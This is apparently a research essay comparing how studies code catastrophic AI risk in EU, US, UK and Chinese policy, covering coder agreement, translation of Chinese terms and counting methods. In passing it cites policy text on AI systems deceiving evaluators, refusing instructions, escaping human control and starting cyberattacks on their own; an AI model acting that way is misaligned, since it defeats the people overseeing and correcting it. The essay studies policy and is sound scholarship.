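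The sceptics are right, however, that in the worst case a developer under commercial pressure could decline a test, or take part and release the model anyway, and the institute could do little beyond publishing what it knew. Burnham has asked AISI to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. If other governments write these standards into law, AISI, despite having no powers, could shape rules that bind developers abroad before any bind developers in the UK.

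## Studies that have coded AI policy across these jurisdictions

Researchers have coded AI policy by hand, scored it against rubrics and sorted it with language models. No single study seems to have compared how much attention the EU, the US, the UK and China give to catastrophic risk. The closest studies cover two or three of the four governments, or rely on an archive of mostly American documents.

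### Coding by hand

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded American and Chinese documents in their original languages. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the US, and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. They adapted AGORA's categories, which were designed for whole documents, to single passages, and added a category for "dangerous capabilities", which covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

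The researchers then graded how closely the two countries' views of each risk matched. Overlap was "strong" if nearly all the material showed the same understanding of the risk, "moderate" if there was some overlap but also important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the risk differently.

Dangerous capabilities got a "moderate", but the result varied a lot within the category:

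- On CBRN weapons the overlap was quite strong, although Chinese documents mentioned chemical and biological risks less often. Biden's executive order asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. In China, the state research institute CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.
- On cyberattacks there was some common ground. A Chinese draft standard mentioned that people might use AI to write malware, while American documents worried more about helping rival states.
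- On persuasion the researchers found little recognition in China that it could be a dangerous capability.
- On autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control they found some Chinese concern, but called these "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

The last finding may partly reflect who wrote the documents. Federal executive bodies wrote 161 of the 189 American passages (85%), many of them in Biden's order. Chinese party and state bodies wrote only 34% of the Chinese passages, while companies wrote 48%. The study is therefore partly comparing a presidential order with company white papers, and a company has less reason than a president to discuss threats to the whole country.

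The grades also measure similarity rather than attention. Two governments could get a "strong" if each wrote one sentence about the same danger, or a "weak" if one wrote a hundred pages about it but the other understood it differently.

The researchers flagged uncertain passages for the team to discuss, an editor checked samples from the whole set of coded passages, and two researchers graded each case of overlap independently before settling their disagreements. They chose not to calculate a formal agreement statistic because they considered this kind of coding interpretive. This is a reasonable way to produce a careful reading, but it doesn't show how often another team would have given the same passages the same labels.

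*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read every line, recorded each risk that a policy named and grouped similar risks together. This gave them 314 detailed risks, which they sorted into 45 groups and then combined into 16 and finally four. They did not use language models, because a model might have invented risks that were not in the texts. Their account of the method includes no statistic for agreement between coders.

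The choice of documents limits what AIR 2024 can show about catastrophic risk. The researchers were looking for prohibitions, so they chose government policies with some binding restrictions and companies' rules for users. They left out the safety frameworks companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which are the company documents most likely to discuss weapons tests and loss of control.

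Even the nearest category, "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", is mainly about people putting a model in charge of something without a human in the loop. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly covered it, while more than ten covered each of the main categories of system security. The study also predates the loss-of-control requirements in the EU's Code of Practice.

AIR 2024 shows that counting risk categories can mislead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was among the companies that covered the most risks, but it was also the only one that operated in the EU, the US and China, so it had three sets of rules to consider. AIR 2024 also points out that Chinese regulators' requirements to prevent some risks, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. So a government could cover many risks while paying little attention to catastrophic ones.

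Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by leaders instead of coding policies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wasil and Durgin found concern in both the US and China about artificial general intelligence, loss of control and "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. This is good evidence that leaders in both countries have raised extreme risks. But because the collection contains only statements about extreme risks, it cannot show how often leaders mention them compared with jobs, chips or economic growth.

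### Which findings are out of date

Siddiqui's team finished its analysis in June 2024, and both countries' policies have changed a great deal since then.

The largest change concerns loss of control. The researchers collected their documents before TC260's framework and Xi Jinping's warning in Shanghai. Since then Trump has revoked the order that supplied much of the American evidence, and his June 2026 order left out human control. If someone repeated the study with documents the two national governments issued in 2026, I would expect China to discuss loss of control more than the US.

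That result would not hold for the US if state laws were included, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois all deal with loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded policies below the national level. That exclusion mattered less in April 2024, when none of the three laws existed.

Their findings on testing and registration are also out of date. CAICT's benchmark now also covers deception and loss of control, so Chinese testers no longer treat dangerous capabilities only as forbidden content. The "moderate" overlap on licensing and registration was based partly on the reporting duty in Biden's order, which no longer exists.

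The finding on weapons has held up better, since China's main generative AI standard still leaves out chemical and biological weapons. The researchers also recommended official talks on how to test models for capabilities relevant to national security. The two governments now expect to exchange testing practices, which would be a step in that direction.

### What one person's scores can support

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations on 29 risks. The scale had four points:

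- 0 if the document did not address the risk;
- 1 if it only acknowledged the risk, for example in a preamble;
- 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices;
- 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions.

This scale is close to the distinction between mention, provision and enforcement, but it doesn't cover money and staff. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight domains, and 88% of the documents' domain scores were 0 or 1.

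"Alignment and control" had the highest average score of any domain, at 1.04, followed by "security and conflict" at 0.73 and "long-term and existential" risks at 0.67. Economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, scored 2.3 on both. Franklin concluded that voluntary company commitments do better than the most comprehensive binding law on the risks that matter most for frontier models.

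One person gave all the scores, so it is unclear how much they would change with a different scorer. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check them.

Random disagreements about single scores would probably not matter much. A typical domain has three or four risks, so changing one score by one point moves a document's result for that domain by about 0.25 to 0.33. Closing the gap between the AI Act and Anthropic's policy on alignment and control would take three or four such changes, all in the same direction. The small gap between security and existential risks is less robust, since four or five changes in total across the 21 documents could close it.

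A disagreement about how to read the AI Act would matter much more. The Act's text names control problems only in Recital 110, which is part of the preamble, and Franklin's rules allow a preamble a score of at most 1. But someone who read the recital together with Article 55, the Code of Practice and the Commission's power to fine could reasonably give a 3. Doing so for just two risks in the domain would raise the Act's score from 1.3 to at least 2.3, and Anthropic would lose its lead.

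The overall average also depends on which documents are in the sample. Declarations have no penalties, so they can never score 3. If Franklin had added five declarations that scored 0 on everything, the average would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.52, although no government's policy would have been weaker.

An average score can also obscure an important law. Franklin lists monitoring for deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' goals) among 11 risks with almost no coverage. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some kinds of deception by their models. If such a law earned the maximum score and the other 20 documents scored 0, the average would be only 0.14, which would look like almost no coverage no matter how many developers the law applied to.

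I would therefore trust the study's broadest result. More than a third of the domain scores would have to be too low for documents that do more than acknowledge a risk to be as common as those that do not, and that would be a lot of error for one careful reader. I would be careful with the rankings, because the comparison between the AI Act and company policies depends on a legal interpretation that other readers could reasonably reject.

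*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a Harvard project's tool for scoring policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers consulted subject experts and used text analysis to build the rubrics, and they publish the weights so that users can see and disagree with them. However, the goals are too broad to isolate catastrophic risk. A rule against AI-assisted bioweapons and a rule on stolen trade secrets could both count towards safety or national security.

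### Sorting documents with language models

Language models make much larger studies possible because they can read a thousand documents in the time a person takes to read a few. The largest studies use AGORA, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. They created the archive partly because people who studied AI governance lacked shared concepts for describing it.

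AGORA contains laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. It usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as laws on dangerous pathogens or computer crime. Most of its documents are in English and come from the US, mainly the federal government. One study found 684 US federal documents that met its criteria in an archive of just over 1,000, which leaves about a third for the American states, companies and the rest of the world.

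Many of the laws are not in force either. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, summarises an April 2026 report on the archive, in which 44% of the legally binding documents were enacted, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. The figures are second-hand, but they fit with the large number of American bills that fail.

The largest project, a collaboration between MIT and Georgetown, began with *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET explains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so they used it to classify more than 950 documents by the risks each covers. By April 2026 they had extended the work to more than 1,000 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

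Six documents are very few for choosing a model that will code a thousand. All six came from US jurisdictions, so the test gives no evidence of how well the model codes a Chinese standard or an EU regulation, even in English. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative published its maps, it was still carrying out a systematic validation study and relied on spot checks.

The team has found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text only contains language about governance. "Governance failure" came out as one of the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model interprets this category too poorly for the finding to be used. The model may classify a document that sets up an oversight board as discussing how oversight fails. It could make a similar error with catastrophic risk, for example by treating any mention of "human oversight"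 as concern about losing control.

The best figures on the risk categories closest to catastrophe cover US federal policy. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the project's classifications for 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A document had "good coverage" of a risk if it described governance measures clearly and in some detail, typically in a paragraph or more. The table shows the three categories closest to catastrophe and three others for comparison.

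| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |

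Federal documents mention weapons and mass harm more often than discrimination, even though much of the public debate has been about bias. They also cover weapons and mass harm in more detail than most other risks. About 43% of the documents that mention the risk have good coverage of it, the third-highest rate among the 23 risks that federal documents mention.

AI systems that pursue their own goals get much less attention. Only 38 documents mention them, and ten (1.5% of the total) cover them well. The true figure for loss of control may be somewhat higher, because the same concern can fit more than one category. Biden's order, for instance, describes evading human control as a capability a model might have, so a classifier could easily put it under dangerous capabilities instead.

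One document may mention all three categories, so their counts cannot be added together. The number of documents that mention at least one is between 123 (18% of the total), if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 273 (40%), if they do not overlap at all. The share that concerns real catastrophe must be lower than the share that mentions at least one category, because the category for weapons and mass harm also includes ordinary cyberattacks.

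The dataset includes both laws and bills that never passed, so Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of attention in documents, not of how well the government regulates a risk. The dataset ends before the two most relevant federal documents of 2026, the June order on cyber capabilities and the White House Accord. It also lacks classified documents, which probably affects the results for weapons more than those for privacy.

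### Does the choice of model change the result?

The MIT project uses one model for all its classifications. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), by a team at Japan's AI Safety Institute, tests how much the choice of model can affect the results of a related task. The team asked five models to compare the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including Biden's order and Trump's AI Action Plan. For each pair, the models scored similarity from 0 to 5 on 15 subjects.

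The scores varied substantially with the choice of model, even though all five models had the same instructions and settings. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed particularly often. The experiment probably understates how much the choice of model matters, because a separate model had already picked out the relevant passages in each document, so the five could disagree only about how similar those passages were.

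Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs, generally within about a point of each other. The models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, which is a lot on a scale that goes up to 5. However, the researchers all worked from the same machine-written summaries, so they may have agreed more than if each had read the original documents.

The MIT results may still be right, since the Japanese team used different models, and judging how similar two documents are may be harder than deciding whether one document mentions weapons. But the Japanese team's findings are a good reason to repeat the MIT classification with other models before relying on small differences. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. Carvão and colleagues also warn that scores from commercial models vary with the model and the wording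 of the prompt.

The Japanese study provides little information about catastrophic risk. One of its 15 subjects combines critical infrastructure, CBRN weapons, dual-use technology and autonomous agents, so two documents could get a high score because both discuss power grids. None of the ten documents in the study is Chinese or an EU law.

### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly that governments mention risks much more often than they do anything specific about them. Franklin found this by reading 21 prominent documents, and Hung and colleagues found it by using a machine to classify 684 American ones. For any given risk, fewer than half of the federal documents that mentioned it covered it well. Because the methods are so different, the same mistake is unlikely to have produced both results.

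Both studies also found that economic and social risks get less attention than most technical ones. Only 36 of the federal documents mention inequality and worse jobs, and 16 mention the devaluation of human effort. Catastrophic risk is therefore not the most neglected subject in AI policy, although loss of control is nearly the most neglected in the federal documents.

The studies agree less on whether governments pay more attention to weapons or to control. In the American federal documents, weapons and dangerous capabilities each come up about three times as often as AI with its own goals. Siddiqui's team likewise found that China was more clearly concerned about CBRN weapons than about autonomy. But Franklin gave alignment and control the highest average.

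I think the difference comes mostly from the documents and the categories. Franklin included the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which discuss control at length and raise the average. Governments also have decades of experience with weapons, and officials writing about AI and pathogens can start from existing biosecurity policy. They have much less to start from when writing about a model that deceives its developer. For government policy alone, the evidence that weapons get more attention is stronger, though it mostly concerns the US and mostly predates the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

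### The missing comparison

The gap in the research is easiest to see from the government documents and statements that each study covers.

| Study | EU | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIR 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasil and Durgin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hung and colleagues | No | Federal only | No | No |
| Semitsu and colleagues | No | Federal only | One research agenda | No |

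The UK is almost completely absent from these studies, possibly because it has so little AI law to code. The studies therefore largely leave out the government whose institute does some of the most detailed work on catastrophic risk. Franklin's study is not in the table because it reports averages by risk and by document, and many of its documents do not belong to any one government.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) discusses all four governments, along with Brazil and Russia. It examines the visions of the future behind AI policy, including the prevention of existential risk, and links the British institute's focus on frontier models to that idea. Its short discussion of selected examples can suggest that British policy is unusually concerned with extreme risks, but it includes no counts that could test this.

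The MIT project could come closest with its existing data. Its online charts let users break the results down by jurisdiction, and AGORA includes the EU AI Act and a version of the Chinese framework, so anyone could count how many Chinese documents cover weapons well. But that count would depend mainly on how many Chinese documents AGORA's editors had collected. Percentages would correct for the number of documents but not for how the editors chose them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns against treating the patterns it found as representative of AI governance worldwide.

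Nobody appears to have coded the main documents of all four governments separately for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a study would need to include the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and the UK AI Security Institute's publications. It would also need to record legal force separately from subject, and use coders who can read the Chinese texts in the original.

This project would not have to be very large, because there are probably a few dozen documents that matter most, about as many as Siddiqui's team coded by hand. Two groups could code them independently and publish how often they agreed, which no hand-coded comparison of American and Chinese policy has done.

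## Whether the same codes mean the same thing in different languages

Researchers coding the main documents of all four governments would have to apply one set of categories to English and Chinese texts, but the most important terms don't match. Chinese uses one word, 安全 (anquan), for both safety and security. Another, 失控 (shikong), can describe anything from a faulty machine to humanity losing control of AI. EU regulations add to the problem because they exist in 24 official languages, and every version has equal legal authority.

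### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against attackers. The Chinese word 安全 covers both, so translators have to choose. It appears twice in the Chinese title of the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and CSET translated it first as "Cybersecurity" and then as "Safety". CSET's introduction to its translation of the final version, also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, uses both words to describe the standard's purpose. Concordia AI calls what appear to be the same standards "AI security" standards. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) also uses "security", and a China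 Daily article about the AI Safety Governance Framework refers to "AI security risks".

A search for "AI safety" in English translations partly measures the translators' word choices. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 uses "safety" in 21 of the 28 numbered headings and appendix titles on its English contents page, and "security" in none. A search for "safety" would make the framework look like the opposite of Trump's June 2026 order, which never uses the word, even though both deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks.

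Searching the Chinese text for 安全, by contrast, finds far too much, because the word is part of the terms for national security, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and the "safety alignment" of models. Principle 1.1 of the framework contains it three times, once in "national security", but not in its phrase about human survival.

The shared vocabulary can also make policies look more alike than they are. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the belief that China "cares about the same safety risks" as American developers, and gives the bilingual pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". Translation can change word order. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) prints both names of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and the Chinese one, roughly "China AI Development and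 Safety Research Network", puts development first.

European languages also differ in how they distinguish safety from security. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk lists "safety" and "public security" separately in English, but German uses *Sicherheit* for both. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, whose meanings depend on the field. In aviation, *sécurité* is safety and *sûreté* is security, but nuclear safety is *sûreté nucléaire*.

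The EU AI Act's language versions are useful for testing a coding scheme because they have the same legal content. If researchers coded Articles 51 to 55 in English, French and German, any difference in the results would have to come from the languages or the coders.

### Loss of control without the word

The word 失控 does not reliably mark where TC260's framework discusses loss of control. The table lists six passages from version 3.0, drawn from the preface through the risk entries on cyberattacks.

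| Passage | Key Chinese wording | Found by a search for 失控 |
|---|---|---|
| Preface: AI might outrun human foresight and control | 超出人类的预判和掌控 | No |
| Principle 1.5: agents' behaviour gets out of control | 行为失控 | Yes |
| Introduction to the risk list: AI escapes human control | 脱离人类控制 | No |
| Section 2.1.1(d): models deceive evaluators and refuse instructions | 行为偏离预期 | No |
| Section 2.2.2(d): one robot in a group goes wrong | 单体失控 | Yes |
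| Section 2.2.3(c): an agent starts a cyberattack on its own | 自主化网络攻击 | No |

The search finds two passages, one of which is about a malfunctioning robot. It misses four of the five passages in which an AI system escapes control or acts against its instructions, including the most serious one. A longer list of search phrases would work better, but someone who reads Chinese would have to choose them, and choosing them is a form of coding.

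English searches also produce errors, as with the passage in version 2.0 on "loss of control" over weapons knowledge. In version 3.0, TC260 translates 衍生 (yansheng) as "secondary" in heading 2.3, which introduces a group of risks, and as "derivative" in heading 3.3, which introduces the countermeasures to them. A researcher who searched the headings for "derivative" would find the countermeasures but miss the risks, which include AI fully escaping human control. "Secondary" could also mislead English readers by suggesting lower importance, whereas 衍生 means that the risks arise from something else.

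TC260's own translation contains the inconsistency, so using an official English text doesn't solve the problem. TC260 also supplied the English text of version 1.0, which SESEC published with a disclaimer of responsibility for inaccuracies or misunderstandings.

### Agreement on a rare category

Human coders can recognise a passage about loss of control whatever words the drafters chose, but researchers have to show that different coders identify the same ones. The simplest measure, the percentage of passages on which two coders agree, is misleading when a category is rare.

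Suppose two coders each read 100 passages and mark 10 of them as catastrophic, and five of those are the same.

| | Second coder: catastrophic | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: catastrophic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coders agree on 5 + 85 = 90 passages, so raw agreement is 90%. However, they would agree on most passages even if each had marked 10 at random. The probability that both would mark a given passage as catastrophic is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%.

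Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" by the usual convention, which *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) follows. But both coders marked only five of the 15 passages that at least one of them marked as catastrophic. If each coder had marked half of the passages as catastrophic, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

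The same kind of disagreement can arise within one language. On a generous reading, five of the framework's first 28 risk entries bear on catastrophe, and on a strict reading only two of those five do. The two readings agree on 25 entries (89%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.52.

A combined kappa can also hide a failure in one language. Suppose the coders read 100 English and 100 Chinese passages, and each coder again marks 10 in each language. They agree on nine of the marked passages in English but only one in Chinese.

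| Passages | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 82% | 0.00 |
| Both together | 90% | 0.44 |

The combined result is the same as in the first example, even though the coders agree almost perfectly in English and no better than chance in Chinese. Any difference they reported between American and Chinese policy would be unreliable. A study of catastrophic risk therefore has to report agreement separately for each category and language, and it needs enough examples of the rare categories. With 100 passages, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

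*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), a study of how language models adapt mathematics problems to other cultures, shows how to report agreement between coders. Two people coded the same 966 items, and the paper gives both the overall kappa, 0.859, and the kappa for each language, from 0.735 for Sicilian to 0.909 for Bengali. Neither coder was proficient in Bengali, but the task was to record visible changes, such as a replaced name or object, rather than to judge meaning. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that coders understood the text. If two coders took every 失控 ("loss of control") for a threat to humanity, they would agree perfectly even where the term meant something else.

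### Coding the originals

The most direct remedy is to have people who read both languages code the original texts, as Siddiqui and colleagues did for American and Chinese documents. Bilingual readers can see that 单体失控 means loss of control of a single robot, and they don't have to choose between "safety" and "security" where the drafters left 安全 ambiguous.

Bilingual coders still disagree. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two co-authors fluent in English and Chinese scored 40 deliberately difficult cases on several moral values, with only a written rubric to guide them. Their agreement on "purity" was 0.58 by weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Experts in the subject also disagree. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (Milano, Plum and colleagues, 2026), two experts sorted sentences from Luxembourgish news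 comments into five kinds of belief about language, or none. They agreed on 78% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.66.

At least some coders would have to work in both languages. Separate English and Chinese teams could each have high internal agreement and still use the same code differently. For example, the English team might reserve "loss of control" for systems that nobody can shut down, while the Chinese team included any agent that exceeded its permissions. The bilingual coders could start by coding the Chinese and English editions of the framework several weeks apart, to check whether they give a passage the same code in each.

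This method is expensive, and it needs archives that keep the original texts. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing simulations of AI policy, keeps the official source text of every instrument that isn't in English and never bases the label on an attached English version.

### Coding machine translations

A team that reads only English could cover all four governments if its coders could work from translations. *Automatic Translation, Context, and Supervised Learning in Comparative Politics* (Courtney, Breen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that this can work. It compared the coding of British, Spanish and German newspaper articles. People who coded computer-translated text got the same results as people who coded directly in the foreign language. Software trained on translated articles also reproduced human coding as accurately as software trained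 on English ones.

Two other studies compared machine translations with official ones. *Automated content analysis across six languages* (Windsor, Cupit and Windsor, 2019) took 3,447 sentences from UN documents that exist in all six languages and translated the five non-English versions into English with Google Translate. It then compared the results with the official English, using a program that counts words in categories, such as words for emotions. *No Longer Lost in Translation* (de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher, 2018) did a similar test on European Parliament debates. It compared word counts and also "topics", groups of words that an algorithm finds because they tend to occur together. In the table, 1 means the machine translation gave the same result as the official English.

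| Original language | UN sentences: correlation of word categories | Parliament debates: similarity of word counts | Parliament debates: correlation of topics by document |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.822 | 0.925 | 0.753 |
| German | 0.814 | 0.915 | 0.824 |
| Mandarin | 0.783 | Not included | Not included |
| All languages in the study | 0.820 | 0.919 | 0.799 |

Mandarin had the lowest correlation of the five languages in the UN test, even though Google already used its newer neural system for Chinese and an older one for the rest. Its correlation was higher for words about psychological processes, at 0.836, and the weakest results were for grammatical words. This is fairly encouraging for policy research, which depends more on words like "pathogen" than on pronouns. Translation systems have also improved a great deal since these tests.

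The studies support using translations to find out what a document is broadly about, but they don't show that a translation preserves the difference between safety and security. Windsor and colleagues explain that their measure counts a substituted word as correct if it belongs to the same category as the original. If "safety" and "security" shared a category, mixing them up would not lower the score.

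De Vries and colleagues point out that random mistakes matter less when researchers add up results over whole documents, but they didn't know whether the mistakes were random. The choice of "safety" for 安全 clearly isn't random, because a translator or program that prefers the word will probably use it throughout. Adding up results also doesn't help when a document has only one sentence on human extinction, because no other sentences can offset a mistake in it.

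Translation can erase distinctions between words. In the French debates, Google Translate often turned several French words into one English word, and its English text had about 33,000 distinct word stems, compared with about 38,000 in the official translation. If *sûreté* and *sécurité* both become "security", someone reading only the English can't tell them apart.

Specialist translations of the documents can take a long time to appear. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET translated one Chinese guideline on AI standards 15 months after it came out in July 2024. A study of Chinese policy that relied on such translations could easily miss a version of TC260's framework.

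### Back-translation

Researchers can check a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. Chew, Weisman and colleagues (2023) did this with tweets in 16 languages, including Chinese, in *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*. They concluded that measures designed for English had "adequate-to-excellent" accuracy when applied to translated text.

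However, back-translation can't detect the problem with 安全. Both "safety" and "security" translate back to 安全, so the wrong choice passes the test too. Windsor and colleagues avoided using machine translation in both directions for a similar reason. Such a test shows whether a translation is reversible, but a reversible translation can still be inaccurate.

Back-translation would be more useful for checking the codebook, which defines each category for the coders. Researchers could translate their English categories into Chinese, have a second translator turn them back into English, and see which ones no longer differ. "AI safety" and "AI security" would probably come back as the same phrase. That would be a reason to replace them with categories based on the cause of the harm, such as an accident, an attacker or the AI system's own behaviour.

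### Language models as coders

Language models can read the originals in many languages, so they might make translation unnecessary. Multilingual sentence embeddings are an earlier, simpler method. They represent each sentence as a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language. Licht (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Classification of Political Texts Using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, recommends them because the established methods require either good translations or separate work in each language.

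*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. It did not test for differences between languages, but it found that recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Models and people disagreed mostly on the same ambiguous texts, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both.

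The tests that compare languages are less encouraging. Milano and colleagues gave models the same comments in Luxembourgish and in German, French and English translations. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds.

| Language of the comments | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
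| Luxembourgish (original) | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| German | 0.551 | 0.518 |
| French | 0.585 | 0.507 |
| English | 0.596 | 0.490 |

On comments with the same content, GPT-5 did best in English and DeepSeek-V3 did best in the original language. A study that used only one model could therefore make one government look more concerned about a risk because the model works better in that government's language.

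There is little evidence for Chinese, and none of it comes from policy texts. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, the two bilingual people had a kappa of 0.58 with each other on purity, but their average score had a kappa of only 0.24 with the median score of five models. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared models with human experts as judges of code comments, and every model had a kappa just below 0.3 in Chinese. Language may not be the main reason for the low agreement, because agreement in English was also lower than the researchers expected, and the models there tended to give lower ratings than the experts.

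A model may also apply English distinctions to texts in other languages. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, found that models' answers in a given language generally matched their English answers more closely than the average across language pairs. A model that works this way might code Chinese documents very consistently but still label each 安全 as either "safety" or "security", even where the drafters meant both.

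*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) offers a good design for a test on Chinese policy. Two trained people practised together on eight stories and then coded another 64 independently. The researchers calculated kappa between each model and each person, so they could compare it with the agreement between the two people. A test on policy texts would need a separate kappa for loss of control, because a model could score well overall by correctly labelling hundreds of passages on privacy.

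### How fine a comparison language permits

Each government's main documents can be compared across languages on whether they address a given catastrophic risk, and whether they mention it in passing or discuss it in detail. For weapons, good translations are probably enough. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have equally authentic Chinese and English texts, so the basic terms have had settled equivalents for decades. The main terms for cyberattacks are also fairly easy to match.

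Loss of control requires more care, because a coder has to judge how serious a failure the drafters had in mind. Apollo Research's three degrees, from deviation to strict loss of control, could serve as codes, with a fourth for passages where the degree is unclear. Bilingual coders would have to apply them to the documents in their original languages. If the coders agreed well in each language, a researcher could say, for example, that Chinese documents discuss misbehaving agents more often than threats to human survival, or that American documents do the opposite.

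Neither keyword counts across languages nor small differences in the share of text about catastrophe support a ranking of governments. The generous and strict readings of the framework's entries differ by 11 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between a Chinese and an American document could come entirely from how the coders understood the category.

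## Whether documents from different legal systems can be counted together

Even when coders agree on what every passage means, they still have to decide what to count. An EU regulation, an American bill, a British research agenda and a Chinese practice guide can each take up one row in a dataset, although the regulation binds companies across the EU and the bill never took effect. The documents differ in length, legal force, where the detail appears, and whether outsiders can read them.

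### One regulation against hundreds of bills

In the EU, rival ideas about AI mostly end up as amendments to one Commission proposal. In the US, any member of Congress or of a state legislature can introduce a bill, and Carvão and colleagues put the number of AI bills from recent years in the hundreds. Most of these bills fail. If a bill lapses and its sponsors reintroduce it in the next Congress, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal may do in January 2027, it counts twice.

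These habits are visible in AGORA, an archive from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The archive's home page, ETO's *AGORA*, lists a collection of US federal laws, both proposed and enacted, and separate collections for the AI provisions of several years' defence authorisation acts. A single statute can therefore supply many entries.

Suppose a researcher measures the share of each legislature's AI output that deals with catastrophic risk. If the researcher counts documents, the EU's share is 100%, because its only document, the AI Act, qualifies. The US share is at most 3%, with six frontier bills out of at least 200. If the researcher counts the Act's articles instead, the EU's share is about 5%, because 6 of the 113 are in the chapter on general-purpose models. This change of unit reduces the EU's lead from 97 percentage points to about two.

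### The same subject with different force

Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord both call for outside auditors. Coders who record only the topic would count the two equally, although only the Illinois requirement is legally binding.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU and the UK but not the US or China. Eleven had provisions on all four subjects in the study: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. Japan and Kenya covered all four subjects without any binding law, so a checklist of subjects would rank them equal to the EU.

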